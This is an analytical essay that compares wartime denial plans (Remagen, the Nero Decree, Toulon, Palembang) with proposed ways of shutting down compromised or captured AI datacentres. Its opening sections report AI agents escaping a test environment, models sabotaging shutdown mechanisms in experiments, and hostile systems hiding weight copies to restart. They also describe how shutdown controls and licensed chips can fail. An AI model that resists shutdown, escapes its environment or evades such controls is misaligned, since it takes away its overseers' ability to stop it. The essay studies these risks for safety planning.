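# Lessons from pre-planned infrastructure denial for shutting down compromised AI systems

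## What a denial plan is, and what it would mean for an AI datacentre

A denial plan is a plan made in advance to destroy or disable one's own asset so that an adversary cannot use it. Armies have made such plans for bridges, navies for ships, and governments for oil fields and nuclear weapons. American doctrine has a broader term, "denial measure", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016) defines as an action to hinder or deny an enemy the use of territory, personnel or facilities. It also covers assets that belong to others and actions that were not planned in advance.

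Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. Large AI models run in datacentres, buildings full of specialised chips, and both the model and the chips would be valuable to anyone who seized them. A model may also begin to act in ways its owner cannot control. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Companies and governments are now working on emergency switches. The older denial plans come with a record of what happened when people tried to carry them out, which these new designs mostly lack.

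### A bridge with explosives under it

When an army retreats across a river bridge with the enemy a few hours behind, its general might want the bridge to stand until the last friendly truck has crossed, but to be destroyed before the first enemy tank arrives. Engineers would fix explosives to the piers and run a wire to a firing point on the home bank.

The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) calls this a reserve obstacle and divides the work among three people. The authorising commander, here the general, decides when the bridge may be blown up. The guard commander holds the site and passes on the order. The firing commander, normally an engineer sergeant, sets off the charges on the guard commander's order. A NATO standard, *Orders for the Demolition Guard Commander and Demolition Firing Party Commander* (1999), sets out how the authorising commander issues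 orders to the other two.

Release authority is the right to order that a denial plan be carried out. The general holds it by default and gives the order by sending a code word. But the general may be forty kilometres away and the telephone line may be down, so the general can predelegate, which means giving the guard commander the right, in advance, to fire under stated conditions without asking again. The American manual calls these instructions "emergency firing orders". The conditions can be that the enemy is about to take the bridge, that a set hour has passed, or that either side has made a particular move. According to the manual, the enemy may destroy the guard and find the bridge intact if there are no emergency orders, but a guard who has them may fire too early and spoil later operations. At this bridge, firing too early would strand the rearguard on the wrong bank.

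Readiness means how quickly and reliably the plan can be carried out at a given moment. It depends on people and communications as well as equipment such as the explosives on the piers. Under the manual, the guard and the firing party rehearse with both wire and radio, allow for darkness, smoke and fog, and time each step. They use those times to work out when the decision to fire must be made. Suppose the order takes four minutes to reach the sergeant and the firing takes two. An enemy column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in those six minutes, so the guard commander must decide while the column is at least 3 kilometres away. Staying ready ties up soldiers who could be fighting elsewhere, and under the manual commanders should reserve an obstacle only if it is worth that loss.

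A false activation is a denial measure going off by accident, by mistake or on a forged order. For example, lightning might set off the detonators, a nervous lieutenant might mistake the rearguard for the enemy, or someone who has learned the code word might telephone it in. Each of these has remedies, such as storing the detonators away from the charges or making the lieutenant ring back to confirm the order, but the remedies take time. If they add five minutes, the whole procedure takes eleven, and the column covers 5.5 kilometres in that time. The guard commander must therefore decide while the column is perhaps still behind a hill and nobody can tell whose tanks they are.

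The basic tension in a denial plan is between acting quickly and preventing mistaken demolition. If a bridge is rigged to be blown up within two minutes, a frayed wire or a false order by telephone can also destroy it. Safeguards against both make demolition slower, so commanders must decide earlier, with poorer information. Authorising a lieutenant in advance, known as predelegation, saves the minutes spent waiting for a general but requires trusting the lieutenant's judgement.

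One way to limit the damage from a mistake is disablement, which means making an asset unusable, temporarily or permanently, without destroying it. The engineers might remove a section of the bridge's roadway. The American manual tells commanders to prefer the less damaging course if it will keep the enemy off the bridge. After a false alarm, the engineers can put the section back, but enemy engineers who have brought a spare section can also fill the gap.

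### The parts of a datacentre and the firms that run it

The chips in an AI datacentre do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that produces them, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The weights are stored as files, which the machines load into the chips' memory to run the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it too. Unlike a bridge or an oil well, weights can be stolen while the original stays in place.

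Network links let many chips work together on one model and connect the building to the outside world. Management software assigns jobs to chips, starts and stops those jobs, and checks who may log in. A powerful system spreads across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

The electricity supply has several layers as well. Most sites draw power from the public grid, with batteries to carry the load for the moments after a failure and generators to take over from them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly describes unplugging a datacentre as cutting both its primary and its backup supply. Some new projects hardly need the grid, so an order to the local utility would not turn them off. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision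 of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects with on-site generation as their main source and about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity between them.

A sudden stop can also disrupt the surrounding grid. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* describes how a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia in July 2024 caused 60 datacentres to disconnect at once, leaving the grid with a 1,500-megawatt surplus that required emergency adjustments. That is an average of 25 megawatts per site, and Oracle's planned Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is a hundred times that size. Abrupt changes can also be a problem for on-site power plants. Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid* reports that engines and gas turbines cannot always keep up with an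 AI workload whose power demand changes by tens of megawatts within milliseconds.

An AI datacentre can involve four different firms, though some companies fill two or three of the roles. If an insurance company uses an AI agent, a model with the tools and passwords to act by itself, to settle claims, the insurer is the customer. The developer trained the model and controls its weights. The developer may rent chips from a cloud provider, which may lease space in a building run by a facility operator with its own power and cooling staff. The split between developer and cloud provider is common among the largest companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Data Center Expert Warns Gigawatt-Scale AI Buildouts Could Trigger Rolling Blackouts* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to as much as 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and OpenAI to about 2 gigawatts through Amazon's cloud service. Oracle's Project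 Jupiter campus is part of Stargate, a joint initiative of Oracle and OpenAI.

If the claims agent goes wrong, each firm can stop something different. The insurer can cancel the agent's passwords. A model by itself only produces text. As Perez explains, an ordinary program has to turn that text into an action, and revoking the program's access stops the action whatever the model writes. This doesn't affect the same model running for other customers, but the developer can withdraw the model from everyone. The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account or withhold chips, although Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the provider has no such control over machines a company keeps on its own premises. The facility operator can cut the power, which also stops every unrelated computer in the building. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026)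 warns that interruptions inside datacentres can now endanger vital national functions, because American government and defence systems increasingly depend on datacentres.

In military terms, the operator is whoever runs the asset day to day and would have to carry out the order. At the bridge, that is the sergeant. In a datacentre, it depends on which switch is meant, and the firm that controls the switch may know nothing about what the model is doing.

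### Compromise and capture

Two quite different emergencies could call for a shutdown. Compromise means that an AI system, or the computers running it, acts outside the control of its rightful operator, whether through the AI's own conduct or an intruder's. Capture means that somebody seizes the datacentre or its chips: an invader, the host government, a criminal group or insiders. (The word has other uses. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) it refers to a loss of civilian control over computing that no independent route can restore, with no seizure of a building required.)

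When an AI system is compromised, the aim is to stop it while the rightful operator still holds the building. Speed matters a great deal, and a temporary halt is often enough at first, because the operator can investigate and restart. But the operator cannot assume that the normal controls still work. A stop command may never arrive if it travels through software that the AI or an intruder has taken over.

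Unlike a bridge rigged for demolition, an AI system may resist being shut down. Perez reviews experiments on this. In one set, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown appeared at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour tested. The opposite failure is a false activation, in which a system shuts down on a forged order. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

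Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that how much of the decision to leave to a machine depends on the kind of compromise. Where AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, without any of them intending harm, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that trip at a set threshold and reset quickly, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. This is predelegation to a device. Against an AI that is working to defeat its operators, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of escalating measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for the most drastic measure, shutting down power and industry over a wide area, because a false positive would do so much damage. As at the bridge, the more damage a stop would do, the more checking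 it needs beforehand.

When the threat is capture, the aim is to deny the chips and weights to the captors. Cutting the power achieves little, because they can reconnect it. The chips have to stay unusable, and the copies of the weights on site have to become unreadable. The people who would do this work may have fled or be under guard, and if the captors are insiders, they may be the people the plan relied on. A capture plan therefore has to finish before the captors arrive or work without willing staff on site. It also has to be hard to reverse, which makes a false activation far worse than an unnecessary restart.

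It is hard to deny chips to a captor without also risking accidental shutdowns. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that run only while they hold a valid licence from an outside authority. A broken network connection could then stop a healthy datacentre, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore contact by another route. But a captor who cut the connection on arrival could also keep using the chips until the licences ran out.

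### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to the historical plans and the AI proposals: who can order the plan carried out, how people keep it ready, whether it works when needed, and whether losing the asset stops the adversary.

The last is easy to forget, because a demolished bridge looks like success. The U.S. Army manual opens with a similar case, a minefield that an engineer lieutenant laid near the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia during the Second World War. He had twelve untrained men instead of the promised forty and no tools to bury the mines, and no American guns covered the spot. German engineers lifted the mines from the road and the column drove on, so the minefield made almost no difference. A shutdown could also make little difference if the model is running somewhere else. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous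 AI Activities*, judge that shutting down an AI confined to datacentres is technically fairly straightforward, but may be impossible once it has spread across personal computers. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might hide copies of its weights on ordinary devices and start up again when the emergency measures end.

A search found no published study that applies these questions to both historical denial plans and AI shutdown designs, so the comparison here has no earlier findings to support it. Perez comes closest, comparing AI with escalator stop buttons, emergency shutdowns of process plants and the halting of trains, and asking what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts. Those are mostly questions about safety and law, and an escalator, unlike the infrastructure in a denial plan, does not face an enemy who wants to capture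 and use it.

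## Germany, 1945: the Remagen bridge and the demolition decree

The Mülheim suspension bridge in Cologne fell into the Rhine during an air raid around midday on 14 October 1944. German army engineers had already fixed explosives to it so that they could demolish it if the Allies came near, and a bomb hit the charge. KuLaDig's *Mülheimer Brücke Köln* (2014), an entry in a heritage database for the Rhineland, assigns the army a good part of the blame for this reason. (Kamenir's popular history of the fighting further up the river gives the date as 15 October.) Allied troops were still fighting for Aachen, some sixty kilometres to the west. Because of the denial plan, Germany lost a bridge that its own army needed, although nobody had ordered its demolition.

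According to Kamenir, Hitler reacted by sending the officers he held responsible before a court martial and ordering engineers to remove the charges from the other bridges. *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, describes the new rule that the German high command issued in response. Engineers could place charges on a bridge only when the front had come within eight kilometres, and could attach the igniters only when demolition seemed unavoidable. The officer with tactical responsibility for the area had to give written orders both to prepare the explosives and to fire them.

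This was a reasonable response to Mülheim. KuLaDig notes that the bombs that hit Cologne's remaining bridges in January 1945 mostly went through the roadway and exploded in the river to little effect, although repeated raids did bring some of the bridges down. The railway bridge at Remagen, about forty kilometres upstream, survived several hits that winter. Any of those hits might have destroyed it if it had been carrying live charges.

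The date the rule reached Remagen is less clear. Kamenir writes that the Germans removed the charges from all the bridges after Mülheim, but according to the official history, the order reached Remagen only a few days before the Americans did. If the official history is right, the engineers had almost no time to practise a procedure more complicated than the one they knew.

### Remagen, 5 to 7 March 1945

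The Ludendorff bridge at Remagen carried two railway tracks over the Rhine and into a tunnel on the eastern bank. German engineers had planned its demolition before the war. An electric cable in a thick steel pipe led to the main charges, and if the circuit failed, a man could light a cord by hand to set off emergency charges. Late in 1944 they also planned to blow a ditch across the western ramp to delay tanks until the garrison could fire the other charges. The stone piers had built-in chambers for explosives, but French occupation troops had filled them with cement, as Captain Michael Halloran recounts in the army journal *Engineer* (2009).

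Captain Willi Bratge was the combat commander, with 36 convalescent soldiers under him. Captain Karl Friesenhahn commanded the engineers and was to fire the charges. The anti-aircraft gunners answered to the air force, and the local militia answered to the Nazi party. In *Vor zehn Jahren*, Michler (1955) gives the most detailed account of the two captains' last days in charge, working from Bratge's notebook. A court martial had condemned Bratge to death in his absence, so he had a strong motive to blame others, but Michler gives times to the minute and details that the American histories lack.

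On 5 March Lieutenant General Walter Botsch, who then commanded the sector, went through the demolition with both captains. If no order came from above, they were to fire the charges on their own authority once the Americans reached either of two points on the Bonn–Koblenz road, the junction with the road from Birresdorf or a railway overpass on the side towards the Ahr valley. These were emergency firing orders of the kind in the American manual, and the captains could check by eye whether the condition was met. Botsch also noted Friesenhahn's request for 600 kilograms of military explosive for a new backup charge at the eastern river pier.

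The next afternoon Botsch left to take over a corps whose commander the Americans had captured. He had no time to brief his successor, and the officer who set out to tell Bratge about the change wandered into American positions. That evening Bratge tried to telephone Botsch's headquarters, but it had moved. At one in the morning on 7 March, responsibility for Remagen passed to another corps, most of whose troops were 35 miles from the Rhine. The Americans were at most ten miles from the bridge. The corps commander sent his adjutant, Major Hans Scheller, to Remagen with eight men and a radio. Scheller lost the vehicle with the radio in the dark and then made a long detour for petrol.

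Bratge had raised the alarm on his own responsibility at 16:00 on 6 March, and Friesenhahn had put the charges on the bridge but had not made them ready to fire. That night Bratge warned army group headquarters to expect an attack on Remagen in the morning. The duty officer told him that the tanks Bratge had heard were only guarding the flank of a thrust towards Bonn and Cologne, and suggested that Bratge had lost his nerve.

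Retreating vehicles began to cross at 05:00 on 7 March. The explosive for the backup charge arrived at about 11:00, but there were only 300 kilograms instead of 600, and it was a weaker industrial type. No extra fuse came with it, and the fuse on hand was too short to reach the shelter of the tunnel. At 11:15 Scheller, who knew nothing of the earlier arrangements, took command from Bratge. Bratge passed on the order to prepare the charges at 11:52, and Friesenhahn reported them ready at about 13:00. At almost the same moment, 12:56 by American records, the leading troops of the U.S. 9th Armored Division came out of the woods above the town and saw the bridge still standing.

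Scheller wanted to delay the demolition. According to the official history, an artillery captain had told him that a battalion was on its way with its guns, and Scheller felt strongly that the bridge should not be blown up before fighting units could cross. Kamenir writes that a different officer asked for the delay, an air force lieutenant named Peters who had a battery of secret rocket launchers, but Michler writes that the battery had crossed the river days earlier. The National WWII Museum's *Crossing the Rhine at Remagen* also says that the commander waited so his troops could escape. Few fighting troops seem to have come. When Bratge checked the columns early that morning, he found supply units, rear services and anti-aircraft units changing position, along with three tanks that had no ammunition.

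The sources give roughly the same order of events for that afternoon but different times. The table compares Michler and the official history with the Armored School's *The Remagen Bridgehead*, a training study that American officers compiled from unit reports and interviews.

| Event on 7 March | Michler | Armored School | *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks fire on the bridge | 14:20 | by 15:12 | around 16:00 |
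| Charge under the western ramp explodes | 14:35 | 15:12 | around 16:00 |
| Scheller orders the demolition | 15:20 | not given | not given |
| Backup charge explodes | 15:40 | shortly after 15:12 | at least 15 minutes after the ramp charge |
| First Americans reach the east bank | just before 16:00 | 15:50 | before 16:30 |

A difference between German and American clocks can't explain this, because Michler and the Armored School differ by 37 minutes on the time of the ramp charge but by only a few minutes on the time of the crossing.

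Friesenhahn set off the ramp charge on his own initiative when he saw the Americans. As he ran back across the bridge, a tank shell knocked him unconscious for about fifteen minutes. He reached the tunnel at 14:50, according to Michler's timing, and Bratge told him to blow up the bridge at once. Friesenhahn refused because Scheller had expressly reserved that order for himself. Bratge went to find Scheller among several hundred frightened civilians in the tunnel and threatened to give the order himself, and Scheller gave in at 15:20.

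In the official history, Bratge then waited while a lieutenant wrote down the exact time and wording of the order. Friesenhahn also asked for it in writing, then relented. He turned the firing key three times and nothing happened. A sergeant ran out under fire and lit the backup charge by hand. The bridge lifted and then settled back into place. The explosion tore holes in the planking but left the footpaths on either side intact, and American infantry ran across.

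A captured soldier and several townspeople had told the Americans that the Germans would destroy the bridge at 16:00. The Germans had no such timetable, but the report led the American commander, General Hoge, to press his men to move faster.

### Why the charges failed

Friesenhahn thought he had found out why the demolition failed when his captors marched him back over the bridge that evening. According to Michler, he saw that a tank shell had gone through the deck and cut the firing cable, leaving the two ends almost a metre apart. The official history reports that most Germans who knew the events believed something similar, but it does not rule out sabotage. The Americans did not investigate immediately, and ten days later the bridge collapsed into the river, taking the evidence with it. The National WWII Museum blames a badly placed detonator. *What finished the bridge at Remagen?* (Hansen,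 1962) reports on a reunion where veterans from both sides still could not agree on the cause. A former sergeant of the bridge guard rejected all the theories and said nobody knew why the bridge hadn't exploded.

The short delivery of explosive mattered only after the main charges had failed. Halloran treats 600 kilograms as the amount needed to destroy the bridge, which would mean that the garrison had half of what it required. In Michler's account, the 600 kilograms were for the backup charge alone. The main charges were already in place, but the current never reached them. The backup charge then had to destroy the bridge by itself, and the shortage left it too weak.

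The delay may have mattered more than either. Friesenhahn reported that his men last tested the circuit at 15:12 and found it working, so if a shell cut the cable, it did so after that. He would have had a working circuit if he had fired at 14:50, when Bratge first told him to. Botsch's condition for firing without orders had also been met by then, or very nearly. At 13:40 a wounded sergeant told Bratge that American tanks already held the Bonn–Koblenz road. The exact gap depends on Michler's times, and the Armored School's account has the American infantry setting out for the town only at 13:50. But in both versions the tanks were at the bridge before Scheller gave his order.

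The rule made after Mülheim was therefore one cause of the failure, because it gave the right to fire to whichever officer had tactical responsibility. At Remagen that officer was Scheller, who had arrived four hours earlier, without a radio and without knowing the emergency orders his predecessors had agreed. Friesenhahn had loaded the charges the afternoon before, so the rule did not leave the bridge unarmed, as its critics would probably expect. Scheller's own decision to wait for the guns did at least as much harm as the rule.

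Fear probably added to the delay. Kamenir writes that after the Mülheim trials the officers in charge of other bridges worried about firing too soon as well as too late, and Halloran notes that either mistake could carry a death sentence. Under those conditions an engineer has good reason to insist on a written order, even while tanks are shelling the tunnel. Other armies would face the same trade-off in peacetime, including the Swiss and West German armies, which prepared their own bridges for demolition during the Cold War. A safeguard against accidental firing also has to be tested for whether it lets someone fire when they need to, and the high command seems to have designed this one only to prevent a repeat of the last accident.

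### What the failure cost

Almost 8,000 American soldiers crossed in the first 24 hours. According to the Armored School, an action by two battalions grew within a week into an operation by four divisions. The Germans then tried to destroy the bridge from outside, but none of their attacks brought it down. Over nine days they sent 367 aircraft against the crossings. They also fired eleven V-2 rockets and a few rounds from a 132-ton howitzer, and sent seven swimmers with explosives.

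The bridge collapsed by itself on 17 March, while about 200 American engineers were repairing it. The official history gives 28 dead and 93 injured; Hansen gives 24 dead. The backup charge contributed to the collapse. It had wrecked the upstream truss, so the downstream truss had carried the whole load for ten days, through heavy traffic, shelling and repair work. By then the loss made no difference to the Americans, who had opened two floating bridges by the end of 11 March and closed the old one to traffic on the 13th.

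A successful demolition might not have helped Germany much. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Capture of the Bridge at Remagen* notes that the Germans blew up most of the Rhine bridges as American troops reached them, and the Allies still crossed in force later that month with boats and floating bridges. General Eisenhower planned his main attack further north and limited the troops at Remagen to advancing about a thousand yards a day. The official history concludes that the bridgehead hurt German morale and drew in German troops, but the German army would have lost without it, perhaps just as quickly.

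Hitler wanted culprits, and a special three-man tribunal condemned five officers to death: Scheller, Bratge, the anti-aircraft lieutenant Peters, and two engineer majors, Herbert Strobel and August Kraft. Bratge survived because he was an American prisoner, but firing squads shot the other four. (Hansen's report lists only three executions.) Neither Strobel nor Kraft had had the authority to blow up the bridge, and on the night after it fell they had led about a hundred men with explosives in an attempt to destroy it. The tribunal acquitted Friesenhahn, who had turned the key. Michler, drawing on a later investigation of the judges by Koblenz prosecutors, calls three of the four executions miscarriages of justice and writes that the fourth man had no proper trial.

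### The decree of 19 March 1945

The German armed forces announced the sentences on 18 March. The next day Hitler signed a decree on demolitions within Germany, later known as the Nero Decree. It ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations, and of any other property, that the enemy could use at once or in the foreseeable future. The army was to destroy military sites, railways, bridges and communications, and the gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional leaders, were to destroy factories and utilities. The decree also cancelled all contrary instructions.

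The plan for the Remagen bridge was meant to keep the Americans on the far bank, but much of the new decree had no obvious military purpose. The Allied armies brought their own fuel, food and ammunition, and they were going to win within weeks whether or not the waterworks in Düsseldorf still ran. By this stage, a denial plan covering the whole economy would mainly have deprived the Germans who relied on services like the waterworks and had to live there after the surrender.

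Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister and former architect, had argued against such demolitions in a memorandum dated 15 March. He predicted that the German economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and wrote that nobody had the right to carry out demolitions that threatened the survival of the people. According to Speer, Hitler replied that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that it was unnecessary to preserve even what Germans would need for the most primitive existence. Speer is the only source for this remark, which historians often quote.

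### Paralysis in place of destruction

An alternative to demolition was already in use. In September 1944, as the Allies approached Germany's western border, Speer had won Hitler's consent to a policy of *Lähmung*, or paralysis, which applied across the economy. Staff would remove a factory's essential parts, especially electrical ones, and hide them or take them away. The factory could not run under enemy occupation but could start again when the parts were returned.

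Speer sold the policy to Hitler by arguing that the army would soon retake the lost territory and would need the factories in working order. The argument was clever because an official who rejected it would have had to admit that Germany was losing. Hitler evidently came to see through it. The decree of 19 March called it a mistake to believe that Germany could restart installations it left intact or only briefly paralysed, since the enemy would leave only scorched earth when retreating.

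An occupier with the right parts can undo paralysis, just as it can repair a gap in a bridge's roadway. But the paralysis only had to last until the war ended, which in the spring of 1945 was a few weeks away. Dismantling a switchboard would have kept a steelworks idle for that long almost as surely as dynamite. Workers could also reverse the measure if a gauleiter panicked and ordered it too early.

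On 30 March Speer obtained a second order from Hitler, which kept the decree in force but changed its practical effect. The demolitions were only to stop the enemy from using the installations to strengthen his forces, and were not to weaken Germany's own war effort. In industry, lasting paralysis could achieve the same end as destruction. Speer's ministry would carry out the measures and choose the few plants that required total destruction. Total destruction remained the rule for bridges. Speer used his ministry's new powers to confirm his earlier instructions on paralysis.

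Many others obstructed the decree. In the Ruhr, according to Speer's memoirs, mine managers hid their explosives in flooded shafts, and factory guards received submachine guns to keep demolition squads out. The steel executive Walter Rohland helped organise the resistance there. East of Berlin, General Gotthard Heinrici tried to spare the city's bridges, many of which carried water mains, gas pipes and power cables. In Hamburg, Gauleiter Karl Kaufmann had the authority to wreck the port but declined to do it. Few of these people needed much persuading, since owners and managers had an interest in keeping their property, and officials who expected to answer to the Allies had an interest in having saved something.

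### Speer's part in it

Speer told this story at the Nuremberg trial in 1946, where he faced a possible death sentence, and again in his bestselling memoirs. He presented himself as the man who saved Germany's industry from Hitler. The tribunal accepted his opposition to the demolitions as a mitigating circumstance and sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

Later historians have discredited much of this account. In 2003 Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a second memorandum, dated 18 March 1945, the day before the decree. In it Speer urged Hitler to commit every available soldier to defending the Rhine and the Oder, hoping that a few more weeks of stubborn fighting would impress the enemy and bring a better end to the war. This conflicts with the picture of a minister who had turned against the war to protect the population, and suggests that Speer wanted to keep the factories and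 go on fighting.

Speer's record as a witness is also poor. Matthias Schmidt showed in the 1980s that the office chronicle Speer had allowed to reach the German federal archives was a cleaned-up version that left out incriminating passages about the eviction of Jews from Berlin. In his 2017 biography, Magnus Brechtken describes Speer's whole post-war image as a legend that Speer built with the help of willing publishers and historians.

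The decree would also have been hard to carry out without Speer's opposition. Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, sees the failure to carry it out as an early sign that Hitler was losing authority. Orders from Berlin often did not arrive, and those who received them had little time or transport to act on them. American armies surrounded the Ruhr on 1 April, thirteen days after the decree, which left the gauleiters little time to destroy the largest industrial region in Europe while its managers and many of its officers opposed them.

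Speer still played a real role. His memorandum of 15 March and the order of 30 March are genuine, and the order gave every reluctant plant manager a legal reason to remove a few parts and leave the building standing. But he was one of many who refused or stalled, and the outcome did not depend on him.

The refusals were justified even at the time. Hitler, who held the ultimate release authority, was ordering demolitions that could no longer serve the purpose of a denial plan and would have caused great suffering. No safeguard on the orders themselves would have helped, because the decree was authentic and came from the proper source. A written order, which Friesenhahn had asked for at Remagen, protects against forgery or misunderstanding, but not against a head of state who has decided that his country should be destroyed along with him. The remaining protection was that the decree needed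 thousands of people to carry it out, and many of them refused.

Remagen shows the drawback of this kind of protection. Scheller also used his own judgement about when a demolition was justified, and he delayed blowing the bridge for the sake of German soldiers who had not yet crossed the Rhine. To Hitler, he and the Ruhr managers had committed the same offence. They differ in whether the demolition still served a defensible purpose, and a plan that lets operators refuse has to trust them to judge that correctly, sometimes within a few minutes and under fire.

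## Three surprise seizures: Toulon and Palembang in 1942, Chonhar in 2022

The defenders of Remagen had at least a day's notice that the Americans were close. At Toulon and Palembang in 1942 and at Chonhar in 2022, people had feared an attack for weeks but did not know when it would come, and the attacker hoped to arrive before anyone could send an order. Much depended on what the people there could do on their own.

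### Toulon, 27 November 1942

France kept its navy, one of the largest in the world, when it signed an armistice with Germany in June 1940. The terms required French crews to disarm most of the ships under German and Italian supervision, and Germany promised not to use them. Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the navy, prepared for Germany to break that promise. On 24 June he ordered that the ships stay under the French flag with French crews, and that captains secretly prepare to sabotage them so that no foreigner, British or German, could use a ship seized by force.

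Darlan had also assured the British that Germany would never get the ships, but they did not think his word was enough. On 3 July the Royal Navy attacked the French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed nearly 1,300 sailors. The French kept the promise, but Britain had no way to check it and would have suffered badly if they had broken it.

Allied troops landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942. Three days later German and Italian forces moved into southern France, which the Vichy government had administered until then, but they stopped outside the naval base at Toulon. Gabriel Auphan, the navy minister, told the two admirals there to keep foreign troops off the ships without bloodshed, to negotiate if they could, and to scuttle the fleet if that failed. Auphan left office on 18 November, but his order stayed in force, and scuttling parties remained aboard with explosives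 ready.

At about 04:30 on the 27th, the Germans entered the fort where Admiral André Marquis, the port commander, had his headquarters, and arrested him. But his chief of staff telephoned a warning to the dockyard, which passed it to Admiral Jean de Laborde aboard the battleship *Strasbourg*. The main German column then lost its way among the dockyard buildings, and sentries at a gate delayed it further by asking for papers. When the tanks got through at about 05:25, *Strasbourg* sent the order to scuttle by radio, visual signal and boat.

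The crews of the cruisers *Dupleix* and *Jean de Vienne* each had two independent ways to ruin their ship, and the German soldiers who boarded stopped only one. On the *Dupleix*, the soldiers closed the valves that the crew had opened to flood the ship, so the captain had the explosives lit. On the *Jean de Vienne*, they disarmed the explosives, but water was already pouring in through the valves and the ship sank in its dry dock.

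Darlan and Auphan had both told the captains what to do if foreign troops tried to take the ships, so on paper they did not need a signal from Laborde. Most of them had one anyway. The captain of the battleship *Dunkerque* still refused to scuttle without a written order until the captain of a neighbouring cruiser persuaded him. The Germans' wrong turning had probably given him time to change his mind.

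The French sank 77 of their own vessels, including three battleships, seven cruisers and fifteen destroyers, with twelve men killed and 26 wounded. The Germans captured three disarmed destroyers, four badly damaged submarines and 39 small craft. Five submarines put to sea. Three reached Allied ports in North Africa, one reached Spain and was interned, and the crew of the fifth sank it outside the harbour.

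The French originally planned to capsize the ships, but engineers who hoped to recover them after the war had the orders changed so that the ships would settle upright, which also made salvage easier for the Axis. Salvage crews raised the cruiser *Jean de Vienne* on 18 February 1943, twelve weeks after the scuttling, and another cruiser, *La Galissonnière*, two weeks later. Both passed to the Italian navy, which never got either into action, and Allied bombers later hit both at Toulon. The Axis got some use out of a few smaller ships. Overall, salvage gained the Axis little, partly because Italy left the war in September 1943, before it could finish the larger repairs.

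Germany still achieved one of its aims, because a sunken fleet could not join the Allies. Its plans for occupying southern France, which dated from December 1940, were meant to stop the fleet from escaping as well as to capture it. Darlan, who was in Algiers and had changed sides, had asked Laborde to bring the ships to North Africa, but Laborde had refused. After the war a French court sentenced Laborde to death for failing to save the fleet, though he was later reprieved. The submarine *Casabianca*, whose captain had chosen to run for Algiers, later landed troops in Corsica. The standing orders worked very well against the danger they described, but they gave captains no agreed way to save a ship by leaving port.

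### Palembang and Balikpapan, early 1942

Palembang, on Sumatra in the Dutch East Indies, had two large oil refineries separated by a river. Plaju belonged to a subsidiary of Shell, and Sungai Gerong to the American company Standard-Vacuum. Japan was under an oil embargo and wanted both in working order. The Dutch had prepared to destroy them, but had good reason to wait as long as possible, because Allied aircraft were still flying from airfields near the town and needed fuel.

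On 14 February 1942 Japanese aircraft dropped about 180 paratroops near the main airfield and more than 90 near the refineries. The main invasion force was still on its way by sea and river. The paratroops therefore reached the refineries roughly a day before the defenders would have had to abandon them. The Dutch would have expected to do most of the demolition during that day.

At Plaju the paratroops landed close by and occupied the refinery before the demolition crews could wreck it. Dutch troops counterattacked, and the storage tanks caught fire, but the attempt to wreck the plant itself did little serious damage. A smaller party landed in marshy ground on the Sungai Gerong side and failed to take the refinery there, so its crews had time to wreck much of it before the Allies withdrew the next day.

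Plaju and Sungai Gerong are about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of denial plans offers, since both refineries faced the same attackers on the same morning. The most obvious difference is that the defenders held Sungai Gerong for longer. The two companies may also have prepared differently, and it is unclear whether the crew at Plaju could have started demolition without an order. Permission to do so would have helped little once Japanese soldiers stood between the crew and the machinery. It could have mattered in the minutes between the first sight of parachutes and the loss of the plant, but a refinery takes much longer to wreck than a bridge.

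Plaju was refining again before the end of 1942. According to figures in Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*, crude output across the territories Japan had captured in the region was about 40% of its 1940 level in 1942 and 75% in 1943. Sungai Gerong eventually resumed refining too. In January 1945 British carrier aircraft had to attack both refineries. The raids, five days apart, cut Palembang's output of aviation fuel by three quarters. The demolition at Sungai Gerong had given the Allies time, but the Japanese had three years to make repairs.

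Refinery workers who carried out a demolition also had to consider Japanese reprisals. In January 1942, after finding the oilfields on the island of Tarakan mostly destroyed, Japanese commanders threatened to execute the Dutch at Balikpapan, an oil port on Borneo, if they destroyed the installations there. The Dutch carried out the demolition anyway, and the garrison retreated inland. In late February, about a month after capturing the town, Japanese troops killed nearly 80 Europeans on the beach, including clergymen and hospital patients.

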